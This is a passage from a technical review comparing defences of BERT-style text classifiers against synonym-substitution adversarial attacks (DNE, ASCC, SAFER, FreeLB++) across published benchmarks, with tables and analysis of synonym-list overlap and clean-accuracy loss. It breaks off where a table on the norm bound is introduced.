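A high score with a shared synonym list does not determine how well a model will do against a different list. If the attacker's list contains all the defender's synonyms and more, accuracy under an exhaustive search could only stay the same or fall, but the shared-list result doesn't show how far it would fall. If the two lists only partly overlap, accuracy could rise or fall.

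Training on a fixed synonym list can even encourage a model to rely on words that are safe from attack only in the test. Jia and colleagues noticed this problem with words outside the vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors. Their attacker could not replace these words, so training strongly encouraged a model to base its predictions on them. They called relying on these words a valid way to get a high score but not a valid robustness strategy in general, and they deleted the words from the IMDB reviews.

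The reviews kept the many vocabulary words that have no listed synonyms, and the same incentive exists for them. Suppose a review has one telling word with no listed synonym and five with eight each. A model that learns to rely on the first word and discount the others will withstand every attack from the shared list, but an attacker who finds a synonym for that one word may flip the prediction. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report whether their models learned to do this.

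The choice of settings also favours the known synonym list. Dong and colleagues picked the settings of each defence in their comparison for the best accuracy under attack, which is fair to the competitors but tunes every method to the same eight neighbours per word. Jia and colleagues limited their claim to robustness within a "known perturbation neighborhood". They called this robustness necessary but not sufficient for a model that truly understands language.

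In their published version, Zhou and colleagues also tested an attack that didn't use the shared list. They trained CNNs and LSTMs on the usual neighbours and attacked them with TextFooler, which generated synonyms by its own rules. DNE was more accurate than training on adversarial examples, by an average of 30.6% on AG News and 13.4% on IMDB. They report only these differences, not the accuracy of either defence.

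If the differences are in percentage points, DNE's average accuracy was at least 30.6% on AG News and 13.4% on IMDB, and may have been far higher, because the other defence cannot score below zero. DNE's lead had been 12.2 points on AG News and 28.3 on IMDB with the shared list and the unfiltered Genetic attack, so it grew on AG News and shrank on IMDB. The smaller lead on IMDB could mean that DNE lost much of its protection there, or that the other defence held up better than expected.

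The two lists in this test were also closely related, because TextFooler searches counter-fitted vectors too. For vectors of length 1, the defender's distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, well above TextFooler's minimum of 0.7. If both sides used the same unit-length vectors, all eight of the defender's synonyms would be among the attacker's 50 candidates before the checks on grammar and meaning. The attack on DNE therefore used a longer list from a similar source, which is an easier test than a list from a thesaurus or a language model.

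## Independent tests with different synonym sets

When Zhou and colleagues attacked DNE with TextFooler, both the attack and the defence took their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues gave the attackers a counter-fitted list and the defenders a list of neighbours in plain GloVe space. Under TextFooler on AG News, a BERT classifier's accuracy was 19.1% with no defence, 28.7% with DNE, 28.2% with ASCC and 51.5% with FreeLB++, which needs no synonym set.

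The benchmark is independent of ASCC but not entirely of DNE, because Xiaoqing Zheng, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Kai-Wei Chang worked on both DNE and the benchmark. They had little reason to make DNE look weak. However, Li and colleagues introduced FreeLB++ in the benchmark paper, so they had a new method to promote.

### Limits on the attackers

Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT and put the same four limits on every attack:

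- The attacker can choose from at most 50 replacements per word.
- The attacker can change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. For texts of average length, this means 13 of 44 words and 20 of 208.
- The Universal Sentence Encoder must give the altered text a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- The attacker can send at most 50 queries per word of the text, or 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review.

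Li and colleagues chose 50 replacements because, in a preliminary test, longer lists hardly lowered the accuracy of undefended BERT any further. The attacks that needed a word list used GloVe neighbours in that test, but counter-fitted vectors in the comparison of defences.

The benchmark uses three attacks, TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, each on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. It leaves out the Genetic attack, which was slow in preliminary runs and did poorly under the query limit, so it doesn't repeat the attack that Zhou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues relied on most.

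Of these three, only TextFooler relies entirely on a fixed list. BERT-Attack's candidates vary with the sentence, both in the benchmark and in TextAttack, the open-source attack library that Li and colleagues built their code on. TextAttack's version of the *TextBugger* attack uses five kinds of edit, four of which change characters, for example by inserting a space or swapping two letters. A defender with the attackers' counter-fitted list would therefore still not have BERT-Attack's candidates or TextBugger's misspellings.

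### Changes to the defences

Li and colleagues took each defence's settings from its original paper, with two exceptions. They gave attackers and defenders separate synonym sets, and they used the same rule for all defences that combine predictions on random variants of a text. Those defences include DNE and SAFER, a certified defence that replaces words with random synonyms. The rule averages the classifier's raw scores over 100 variants of each news item and 16 of each film review. It replaced DNE's weighting, which favours confident predictions.

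The rule for combining the variants' predictions can matter more than the synonym set. Under TextFooler on AG News, SAFER's accuracy was 31.8% when it averaged the variants' scores and 78.6% when it took a vote on their predicted labels. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a weakness of the attack. When nearly all the variants get the same label, replacing one word seldom changes the result of the vote, so the attacker can't tell which replacements help. They recommend averaging until someone develops an effective attack on voting. This seems sensible, but it means they did not test DNE exactly as Zhou and colleagues designed it.

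### Accuracy with separate lists

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under each attack, in percent.

| Dataset and defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, undefended | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| AG News, DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
| AG News, ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| AG News, SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| AG News, FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
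| IMDB, undefended | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| IMDB, DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| IMDB, ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| IMDB, SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Under TextFooler on AG News, DNE raised accuracy by 9.6 points and ASCC by 9.1, compared with 32.4 for FreeLB++. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points, so DNE and ASCC protected the model. But training on a GloVe synonym list gave them no advantage over three older norm-bounded methods, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT, which reached between 31.0% and 31.8% without any synonym list.

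ASCC did worst on IMDB, where it raised accuracy by 9.1 points under TextFooler, 8.8 under TextBugger and 5.2 under BERT-Attack. It also did little to increase the number of queries an attack needed. TextFooler averaged 646 queries per review against ASCC, compared with 488 against undefended BERT and 1,223 against DNE.

DNE's best result was under BERT-Attack on AG News, where it tied with FreeLB++ at about 42%. One possible reason is that DNE's synonym list had more in common with BERT-Attack's candidates than with TextFooler's. GloVe neighbours and the predictions of a masked language model both tend to be words that occur in the same contexts. But FreeLB and TA-VAT, which use no synonym list, did slightly better, at 43.9% and 45.0%. On IMDB, FreeLB++ was 12.9 points ahead of DNE under the same attack.

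The separate lists also changed how DNE compared with adding adversarial examples to the training data. Zhou and colleagues had found DNE ahead by an average of 30.6% on AG News under TextFooler. In the benchmark, training with adversarial examples gave 38.6% accuracy, 9.9 points above DNE. However, Li and colleagues point out that generating these examples requires knowing the attack in advance, so this defence's training used information about the attacker's substitutions that DNE's did not. On IMDB, DNE was still ahead by 9.0 points under TextFooler and 19.6 under BERT-Attack.

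These accuracies are far below those originally reported for DNE and ASCC. For BERT with ASCC on IMDB, Dong and colleagues measured 70.2% under the Genetic attack, compared with 19.4% under TextFooler in the benchmark. The separate synonym lists can explain only part of the drop, because TextFooler also had up to 50 replacements per word and the Genetic attack only eight. The length of the attacker's list affects accuracy even for a model not trained on synonyms. In *MaskPure* (2024), undefended BERT on AG News had an accuracy of 16.5% when TextFooler could use 50 synonyms per word and 29.5% when it could use 12. On IMDB, the accuracies were 0.9% and 5.3%.

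### Training with the attacker's list

Li and colleagues attribute the weak results of region-based training mainly to the difference between the synonym sets used in training and in the attack. To test this, they also trained DNE, ASCC and SAFER with the attacker's set. The results with separate sets are identical to the AG News results in the main comparison, so this test evidently used AG News too. It covers TextFooler and TextBugger but not BERT-Attack.

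We can measure the benefit of sharing as the part of the gap to FreeLB++ that it closes:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with a shared set} - \text{accuracy with separate sets}}{\text{accuracy of FreeLB++} - \text{accuracy with separate sets}}.$$

For DNE under TextFooler, this is $(44.9 - 28.7)/(51.5 - 28.7) = 16.2/22.8$, or 71%. Each pair of accuracies in the table lists the result with separate sets first, then the result with a shared set.

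| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | Gap closed | TextBugger | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 93.9 / 93.4 | 28.7 / 44.9 | 71% | 28.2 / 42.2 | 51% |
| ASCC | 92.3 / 91.4 | 28.2 / 39.0 | 46% | 37.0 / 44.2 | 38% |
| SAFER | 94.3 / 93.8 | 31.8 / 46.6 | 75% | 41.2 / 55.4 | 97% |

All three defences improved under both attacks. Even the smallest gain, 7.2 points for ASCC under TextBugger, is more than three times its standard error. The percentages in the table are less certain. If the samples of attacked texts were independent, the 95% confidence interval under TextFooler would be about 54% to 88% for DNE and 31% to 62% for ASCC. These intervals don't account for differences between training runs.

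The percentages also depend on using FreeLB++ for comparison. Li and colleagues tried several numbers of search steps for FreeLB++ and found 30 the most robust on AG News. In another of their experiments, FreeLB without its limit on the size of the shift scored only 45.8% under TextFooler, presumably because it took fewer steps. If the gap were measured against this version, sharing the list would close 95% of it for DNE and 61% for ASCC.

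Later papers also give mixed results for FreeLB++. In *SemRoDe* (2024), BERT with FreeLB++ scored between 46.4% and 70.0% on AG News under four attacks, and the paper's new defence scored higher under all four. *GenFighter* (2024) left FreeLB++ out of its AG News comparison because it did so badly with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

A comparison with undefended BERT avoids this problem. Under TextFooler, DNE raised accuracy by 25.8 points with the attacker's list and 9.6 with the GloVe list, so it kept 37% of its gain when the lists differed. ASCC kept 46% (9.1 of 19.9 points). Under TextBugger, DNE kept 25% and ASCC kept 65%.

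DNE and SAFER gained between 14.0 and 16.2 points from using the attacker's list, while ASCC gained 10.8 and 7.2. The difference may be because ASCC uses its list only during training, while DNE and SAFER also use theirs at prediction time. With the attacker's list, some of the variants they use at that stage would be more likely to contain the word the attacker replaced. This explanation is tentative because there are only three defences to compare.

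DNE and ASCC may have closed less of the gap under TextBugger partly because that attack uses misspellings, which no synonym list covers. But SAFER also relies on synonyms, and it came within half a point of FreeLB++ under the same attack, so something other than the misspellings must be limiting DNE and ASCC.

Giving DNE the attacker's synonym list raised its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler by 16.2 points, but only to 44.9%. Zhou and colleagues had measured between 85.2% and 89.5% with smaller networks under the unfiltered Genetic attack. This explains only part of the gap of roughly 57 to 61 points between their results and DNE's accuracy without the attacker's list. The rest must come from other changes, such as the attack, the length of the attacker's list, the network and the way DNE combines its predictions.

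### How far the two lists overlapped

Li and colleagues report that 69.7% of the words in the defenders' synonym set also appear in the vocabulary of the attackers' set. For those words, 73% of the defenders' synonyms are also on the attackers' list.

The overlap may seem high, but the 73% is a share of the defenders' list. Robustness depends more on the reverse, the share of the attackers' replacements that the defenders trained on. If $D$ is the defenders' list for a word and $A$ is the attackers' list, Li and colleagues report $|D \cap A|/|D|$, while the share of the attack that training covers is

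$$\frac{|D \cap A|}{|A|} = \frac{|D \cap A|}{|D|} \times \frac{|D|}{|A|}.$$

How much of the attackers' list the defenders' list covers depends on the lengths of both. If the defenders have eight synonyms for a word and the attackers have 50, then 73% of the defenders' list is about 5.8 words, or 12% of the attackers' list. If both lists have 50 words, the coverage is 73%. Li and colleagues don't give the length of the defenders' lists, but eight is more likely for DNE and ASCC, because the original papers use at most eight and Li and colleagues mention no change.

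It is also unclear how many synonyms per word DNE and ASCC trained on when they used TextFooler's synonym set. If they used all 50 of TextFooler's candidates, the test changed the length of their lists as well as the source. If they kept to eight, they covered at most 16% of the attacker's list, apart from the synonyms of synonyms that DNE adds, and the test would understate how much knowing the full list helps the defenders.

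Both figures count each vocabulary word once, regardless of how often it occurs. An attacker needs to replace only a few influential words in a text, and the overlap for those words could be higher or lower than average.

### What the test of shared lists can't separate

Switching from GloVe to the attacker's counter-fitted list gives the defender better synonyms and also makes them more similar to the attacker's, so the test can't separate the two effects.

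The effect of synonym quality probably depends on the task. The antonyms in a GloVe list should do little harm on AG News, where a report about cheap oil has the same topic as one about expensive oil. In film reviews, antonyms can reverse the correct label, and region-based training then trains the classifier to treat opposite words alike. This could be one reason ASCC did so badly on IMDB. The test of shared lists used only AG News, where overlap probably matters more than quality, so the results don't carry over directly to film reviews.

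An experiment could isolate the effect of overlap by randomly splitting each word's counter-fitted neighbours evenly between the defender and the attacker. Both lists would then have the same quality and length but no replacements in common. Comparing this defender with one trained on the attacker's half would show how much the difference in words alone reduces robustness.

SAFER's results also show that separate synonym lists can't fully explain the weakness of DNE and ASCC. SAFER also depends on synonyms and had a separate list in the main comparison, yet on IMDB it was 11.5 to 13.5 points more accurate than DNE under the three attacks, and 20.1 to 27.5 points more accurate than ASCC. SAFER and DNE were closer on AG News, where SAFER was ahead by 3.1 points under TextFooler and 13.0 under TextBugger, but behind by 3.1 under BERT-Attack.

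When all three defences used the attacker's synonym list, SAFER was still 13.2 points ahead of DNE under TextBugger and 7.6 ahead of ASCC under TextFooler. Using a different list from the attacker's lowers the accuracy of every synonym-based defence in this test, but it doesn't explain why ASCC does worse than SAFER.

Li and colleagues also attribute the lower clean accuracy of region-based training to the separate lists, but their own results contradict this. If separate lists had caused the loss, training with the attacker's list should have raised clean accuracy towards the 94.5% of undefended BERT. Instead, it fell from 93.9% to 93.4% for DNE and from 92.3% to 91.4% for ASCC. Each clean accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points on the 7,600 test items of AG News, so the falls may be partly due to chance.

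### ASCC on RoBERTa in 2025

A later test gives a better picture of ASCC. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) trained RoBERTa with ASCC to compare ASCC with their own synonym-free defence, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT). They used the synonyms and settings of Dong and colleagues. The ASCC model's accuracy under TextFooler was 51.9%. The same figure appears in their comparison of training times on IMDB, which indicates that this test also used IMDB.

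The table also includes PGD-AT, a norm-bounded method. Yang and colleagues followed Li and colleagues in running it without a limit on the total shift. All numbers are percentages, and the accuracies under attack come from 800 reviews.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.5 | 14.5 | 25.5 | 5.6 |
| ASCC | 95.4 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 48.1 |
| PGD-AT | 95.6 | 49.4 | 46.8 | 36.5 |
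| FAT | 95.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 55.1 |

ASCC raised accuracy under TextFooler by 37.4 points, about four times its gain on IMDB in the benchmark. It also scored higher than PGD-AT under all three attacks. Its lead of 2.5 points under TextFooler could be chance, but its leads of 6.5 and 11.6 points under the other two are probably real. By contrast, FreeLB++, which also searches without a limit, had beaten ASCC by at least 25.9 points under each attack on IMDB in the benchmark. In the 2025 test, ASCC still lost to FAT under all three attacks, and to TA-VAT, another norm-bounded method, which reached 66.8% under TextFooler.

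TextFooler's list was much closer to the defender's here than in the benchmark. ASCC trained on its usual counter-fitted list, and Yang and colleagues ran the default version of TextFooler in TextAttack, which takes the 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted space. It accepts those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. (The original paper gives 0.7, but according to a note in the library, the released code used 0.5.)

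Most of ASCC's synonyms were therefore probably among TextFooler's 50 candidates from the same source, but they covered at most 16% of a full list. ASCC still reached 51.9%, so a defender may not need most of the attacker's words to get substantial protection, at least when both lists come from similar vectors.

A mismatch between synonym lists can't by itself explain why ASCC failed under BERT-Attack in the benchmark. BERT-Attack took its candidates from a masked language model in both tests, so ASCC had no access to the attacker's list in either. The undefended models also had almost the same accuracy under attack, at 5.8% for BERT in the benchmark and 5.6% for RoBERTa in 2025. But ASCC raised accuracy by only 5.2 points in the benchmark, compared with 42.5 points in 2025.

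Several things could account for the difference. The counter-fitted list used in 2025 may have suited film reviews better than the benchmark's GloVe list, with which ASCC may have trained on antonyms. RoBERTa may also benefit more from the method than BERT. The attack settings also differed. The benchmark allowed changes to at most 10% of the words in a review, while TextAttack's version of TextFooler sets no such limit and its version of BERT-Attack allows 40%, which makes both attacks stronger in this respect. However, to save time, recent versions of TextAttack give BERT-Attack only eight candidates per word by default, down from 48. Yang and colleagues don't state which version they used, but the attack left undefended RoBERTa with 5.6% accuracy, so it was clearly strong enough to be a serious test.

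The amount of training may matter most. Under TextFooler, RoBERTa with ASCC had an accuracy of 2.3% after about five hours of training, which is worse than with no defence, 18.3% after about seven hours, and 51.9% after about ten. FAT reached 30.9%, 64.9% and 74.4% in the same times. ASCC's accuracy was still rising steeply between seven and ten hours, so it may exceed 51.9% with more training.

The accuracy at seven hours is close to the 19.4% that Li and colleagues found for ASCC on IMDB. This may be a coincidence, since the models and attack settings differ. But if the benchmark stopped training ASCC too early, some of its gap to FreeLB++ would be due to training time rather than the synonym list. The test of shared lists wouldn't reveal this if both versions of ASCC had trained for the same time.

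## Why accuracy on unaltered text falls

ASCC lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by only 0.1 points in the 2025 test, but region-based training usually lowers it by more. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, BERT's clean accuracy fell by between 0.6 points (DNE on AG News) and 4.3 points (ASCC on IMDB). A 4.3-point drop is about one more error in every 23 unaltered reviews.

Accuracy on unaltered text may fall because the training region contains words with a different meaning, or mixtures that don't match any word. Training on the hardest cases may also lower this accuracy, regardless of where those cases come from.

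### Words with a different meaning

The best evidence on distant words comes from DNE's settings for synonyms of synonyms, or two-hop neighbours. The parameter $\lambda$ is the expected weight of a two-hop neighbour divided by that of a direct synonym. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues tried six combinations of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ on IMDB. As an illustration, the third column gives the average share of the mixture that two-hop neighbours would make up for a word with eight synonyms and 64 distinct two-hop neighbours. The other columns are accuracies in percent.

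| $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | Two-hop share | Clean | PWWS | Genetic, filtered | Genetic, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 12% | 86.2 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 68.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 42% | 86.2 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 78% | 84.8 | 82.2 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 12% | 85.6 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 75.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 42% | 85.1 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 77.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 78% | 81.6 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 78.2 |

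With $\alpha$ at 1.0, raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.5 lowers accuracy on unaltered text from 85.6% to 81.6%, while accuracy under the unfiltered Genetic attack rises from 75.6% to 78.2%. DNE uses two-hop neighbours only in training, so $\lambda$ doesn't change how it samples at prediction time. The 4.0-point drop must therefore come from training on more distant words.

Most of this loss occurs at the high end of the $\lambda$ range. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points at $\alpha = 1.0$ and does not lower it at $\alpha = 0.1$. This fits the component test, where the complete method used $\lambda = 0.1$ and removing the two-hop expansion hardly changed clean accuracy.

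In the extreme case, Dong and colleagues merged all linked words by giving them the same vector. Accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% both on clean text and under attack, compared with 82.5% on clean text and 79.0% under attack for ASCC. The two figures for merging are equal because swapping words within a group doesn't change the classifier's input. Merging therefore guarantees 71.3% against every listed substitution, whereas ASCC's 79.0% holds only against the Genetic attack's search. An undefended LSTM classified 88.5% of the clean reviews correctly, so if the merged model was also an LSTM, merging lowered accuracy on clean text by 17.2 points.

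Merging does so much harm because two words can each be close to a third without being close to each other. For vectors of length 1, the usual distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. Two links can therefore span up to 58 degrees, and four can span up to 116, which is more than the 90 degrees at which counter-fitting stops pushing antonyms apart. A chain such as "good", "decent", "passable", "mediocre", "poor" (an invented example) can thus join opposites even though each link is reasonable.

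DNE follows synonym links for two steps, and ASCC for one. Both can still separate "good" from "poor", but neighbouring regions may overlap. If "passable" is on the lists of both "decent" and "mediocre", a positive review that contains "decent" and a negative one that contains "mediocre" can produce almost the same training point with opposite labels. The classifier then has to rely on other words in the review.

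Even direct lists can contain poor matches. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows 30 counter-fitted candidates for "On", including "Days", "Dated", "Per", the French "Sur" and the Spanish "Sobre". Lists from plain GloVe vectors also contain antonyms, which is why *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) uses counter-fitted vectors instead.

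Poorly matched synonyms seem to lower clean accuracy only slightly when training picks them at random. The random-synonym baseline of Zhou and colleagues lost 0.1 points with the LSTM on IMDB, and at most 1.6 points across all nine combinations of model and dataset. A worst-case search instead looks for words that change the prediction. If one of nine words on a list is an antonym, random replacement uses it one time in nine, but a successful search may pick it nearly every time.

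### Mixtures that match no word

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.0 leaves each word's average weight unchanged but makes the individual mixtures more even. In the same table of DNE settings, this change lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points at $\lambda = 0.02$, by 1.1 at 0.1 and by 3.2 at 0.5. Mixing words more evenly therefore seems to reduce accuracy more when the mixtures contain many distant words.

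This test doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because $\alpha$ also affects the variants that DNE samples at prediction time, and more even mixtures give the adversarial search more words to use. ASCC's sparsity penalty also suggests that mixing lowers clean accuracy, since it raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points on IMDB by pushing the mixtures towards real words.

But mixtures probably aren't the main cause, because HotFlip trains only on real substitutions and loses about as much accuracy. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy in Dong and colleagues' tests, in points relative to an undefended model.

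| Training | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | SNLI, bag of words | SNLI, decomposable attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (real words) | 5.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| ASCC (hull) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Box | 11.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Ball | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.1 |

On average, HotFlip lost 4.8 points and ASCC 5.2. The table also weakens the argument that a tighter region protects clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues projected GloVe vectors into two dimensions and found that the hull's area averaged 29.2% of the box's and 8.4% of that of the smallest ball containing all the substitutions. Yet clean accuracy fell less with the box than with the hull on SNLI, and less with the ball than with the hull on IMDB. The comparison isn't exact, because box-based training uses a different procedure, and the ball protected much less against attack.

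### Training on the hardest cases

HotFlip's losses suggest that searching for harmful cases lowers accuracy more than mixing does. Training with random real synonyms lowered the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB by 0.1 points, while training with harmful ones lowered it by 5.3. These two figures come from different research groups with different code, but in DNE's component test, which used a single set-up, removing the search raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points. The complete defence lowered the same type of network's clean accuracy by 2.3 points on the test set.

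In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) attacked a model on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, by changing words in each sentence until the model's prediction flipped. They then trained a new model only on the altered sentences, with their original labels. It learned these sentences almost perfectly but classified only about 15% of unaltered test sentences correctly. They also restored the last word changed in each altered sentence, so that the original model was right again. A model trained on these sentences classified about 93% of unaltered test sentences correctly.

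Random guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy, so the model with 15% had learned something close to the reverse of the right rule, probably because it was trained only on sentences that the original model got wrong. The result shows how harmful such examples can be on their own, but it doesn't apply directly to ASCC, which also trains on the original text. When Zhu and colleagues added the altered sentences to the normal training data, clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.4% for undefended BERT.

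The difference was clearer with a stronger search, 30 steps of FreeLB++. Clean accuracy was 93.4% after training on the normal data alone, 92.7% with the restored sentences added and 90.9% with the fully altered ones added. The tests used only 872 sentences, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the 0.7-point drop with the restored sentences could be chance.

Worst-case training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. In the benchmark, FreeLB++ raised it by 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB. When Li and colleagues varied the number of search steps, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and robustness at 30. They suggest that too many steps produce examples unlike the original text. If so, the loss of accuracy would depend on how far the search moves from the original text, and in region-based training it can move as far as the most distant word on the list.

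### What a wider region costs the defender

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's synonyms might add more words to the synonym list to try to cover them. The extra words affect training on every text, but they help only if an attacker uses them or words close to them.

Suppose a share $p$ of incoming texts comes from attackers. Overall accuracy is then

$$(1-p) \times \text{clean accuracy} + p \times \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

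At $\alpha = 1.0$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.5 lowers accuracy on clean text by 4.0 points and raises it under the unfiltered Genetic attack by 2.6. If a fraction $p$ of the texts come from attackers, overall accuracy improves only when $2.6\,p > 4.0\,(1-p)$, which requires $p$ to exceed 61%. The step from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and adds only 0.4 under the attack, which raises the threshold to 90%. This step also lowers accuracy under PWWS and the filtered Genetic attack. By contrast, raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.1$ adds 7.2 points under the unfiltered attack without reducing clean accuracy.

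Widening the region has diminishing returns partly because accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy on the same texts. If the clean accuracies in the table also hold for the attacked reviews, raising $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.5 at $\alpha = 1.0$ cuts the attack's success rate from 11.7% to 4.2%. But the model also gets more reviews wrong before any attack, which cancels most of the benefit to accuracy under attack.

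The gain of 2.6 points is uncertain. Every accuracy under attack in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 reviews. If so, and if the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points.

These attacks also used the defender's own list, so the thresholds don't apply directly to unknown synonyms. Nobody has published a test of DNE's $\lambda$ against an attacker with a different list. The geometry suggests that a wider hull mostly protects against the words the defender adds to it, and a longer list will include more substitutions like "Days" for "On".

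### Why the loss varies between tests

Other tests on BERT found larger losses than the benchmark did. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained ASCC on BERT and RoBERTa. Zhu and colleagues trained ASCC and DNE on BERT. The table gives the points of clean accuracy lost in each test.

| Tested by | Model | Dataset | ASCC | DNE |
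|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | BERT | IMDB | 14.7 | – |
| Li and colleagues | BERT | IMDB | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Li and colleagues | BERT | AG News | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | BERT | IMDB | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | BERT | SST-2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Hoang and colleagues | BERT | IMDB | 3.7 | – |
| Hoang and colleagues | BERT | AG News | 5.1 | – |
| Hoang and colleagues | RoBERTa | IMDB | 0.6 | – |
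| Hoang and colleagues | RoBERTa | AG News | 2.4 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | RoBERTa | IMDB | 0.1 | – |

(For BERT on AG News, Hoang and colleagues print a loss of 4.1 points instead of 5.1. All their printed changes for BERT on this dataset fit a starting accuracy of 94.2%, not the 95.1% they list.)

The size of the drop seems to depend on the model. In tests by Hoang and colleagues, RoBERTa's accuracy fell about 3 points less than BERT's on IMDB and between 1.7 and 2.7 points less on AG News. These gaps are much larger than sampling error on the full test sets, although a second training run might give somewhat different numbers.

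There is less evidence that the synonym list matters. On AG News, clean accuracy fell slightly when Li and colleagues gave the defences the attacker's counter-fitted list, and nobody has made this comparison on film reviews. The largest loss in the table, 14.7 points, came with a counter-fitted list, while ASCC lost only 4.3 points on the same model and dataset with GloVe neighbours. The GloVe list contains more antonyms, so antonyms can't explain the larger loss.

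The remaining possible causes are tuning and other details of training. Dong and colleagues tuned for accuracy under attack, so they may have accepted a larger loss on clean text. Zhu and colleagues built their DNE model on the benchmark's code and took its adversarial settings from the original paper, yet it lost three times as much clean accuracy on IMDB as the benchmark's model. Under TextFooler, its accuracy was 14.9%, compared with 30.7% for undefended BERT. Because the model was less accurate on clean text and also less robust to this attack, poor training is a more likely explanation than a trade-off.

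No study of BERT or RoBERTa has isolated the effect of tuning the defense's settings. The tests that varied DNE's mixture weights and ASCC's sparsity penalty used only smaller networks. It's therefore unclear how much of BERT's accuracy loss a defender could avoid by keeping the same synonym list and choosing better settings.

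## Defences that need no synonym set

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, FreeLB++, which uses no synonym set, protected BERT better than DNE and ASCC in nearly every test and also raised BERT's clean accuracy. A defender who uses no synonym set can't train on the wrong one, but needs another way to choose training points. Norm-bounded training uses the gradient of the loss to choose them. Two other defences, random masking and the removal of a principal component, don't search for harmful points.

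### Norm-bounded training, step by step

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each word's embedding, and $\delta$ a matrix of shifts with the same shape. Norm-bounded training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X+\delta), y)\ \right].$$

The norm here is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so a single ball covers the whole text. The usual search for a harmful $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random shift and repeats

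$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon}\left( \delta_t + \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|} \right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y).$$

Each step has length $\alpha$ and follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the new shift is longer than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ shortens it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction.

Suppose a one-word text has an embedding with two coordinates, the current shift is $(0.3, 0)$, the gradient is $(3, 4)$, the step length is 0.5 and the bound is 0.6. The step adds $(0.3, 0.4)$, which gives $(0.6, 0.4)$ with length 0.72. The projection multiplies this by $0.6/0.72$, and the shift becomes $(0.50, 0.33)$. After the last step, the model updates its weights on the shifted embeddings with the original label. Unlike PGD, FreeLB trains on the shifts from every step, which has the effect of a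 larger batch.

Researchers first applied this kind of training to language models mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and they used bounds as small as 0.01.

### FreeLB++ and the reach of the search

Li and colleagues left out the projection and called the resulting version of FreeLB FreeLB++. Each step adds at most $\alpha$ to the length of the shift, so

$$\|\delta_t\| \leq \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha,$$

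and the number of steps $t$ determines how far the search can go. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, give the default settings of the benchmark's code library as five steps of 0.03 and a random start of magnitude 0.05. With these settings, five steps can reach a distance of 0.20, and thirty steps can reach 0.95.

Li and colleagues trained BERT on AG News with several values of $\epsilon$ to measure the effect of the bound. The table gives accuracies in percent.

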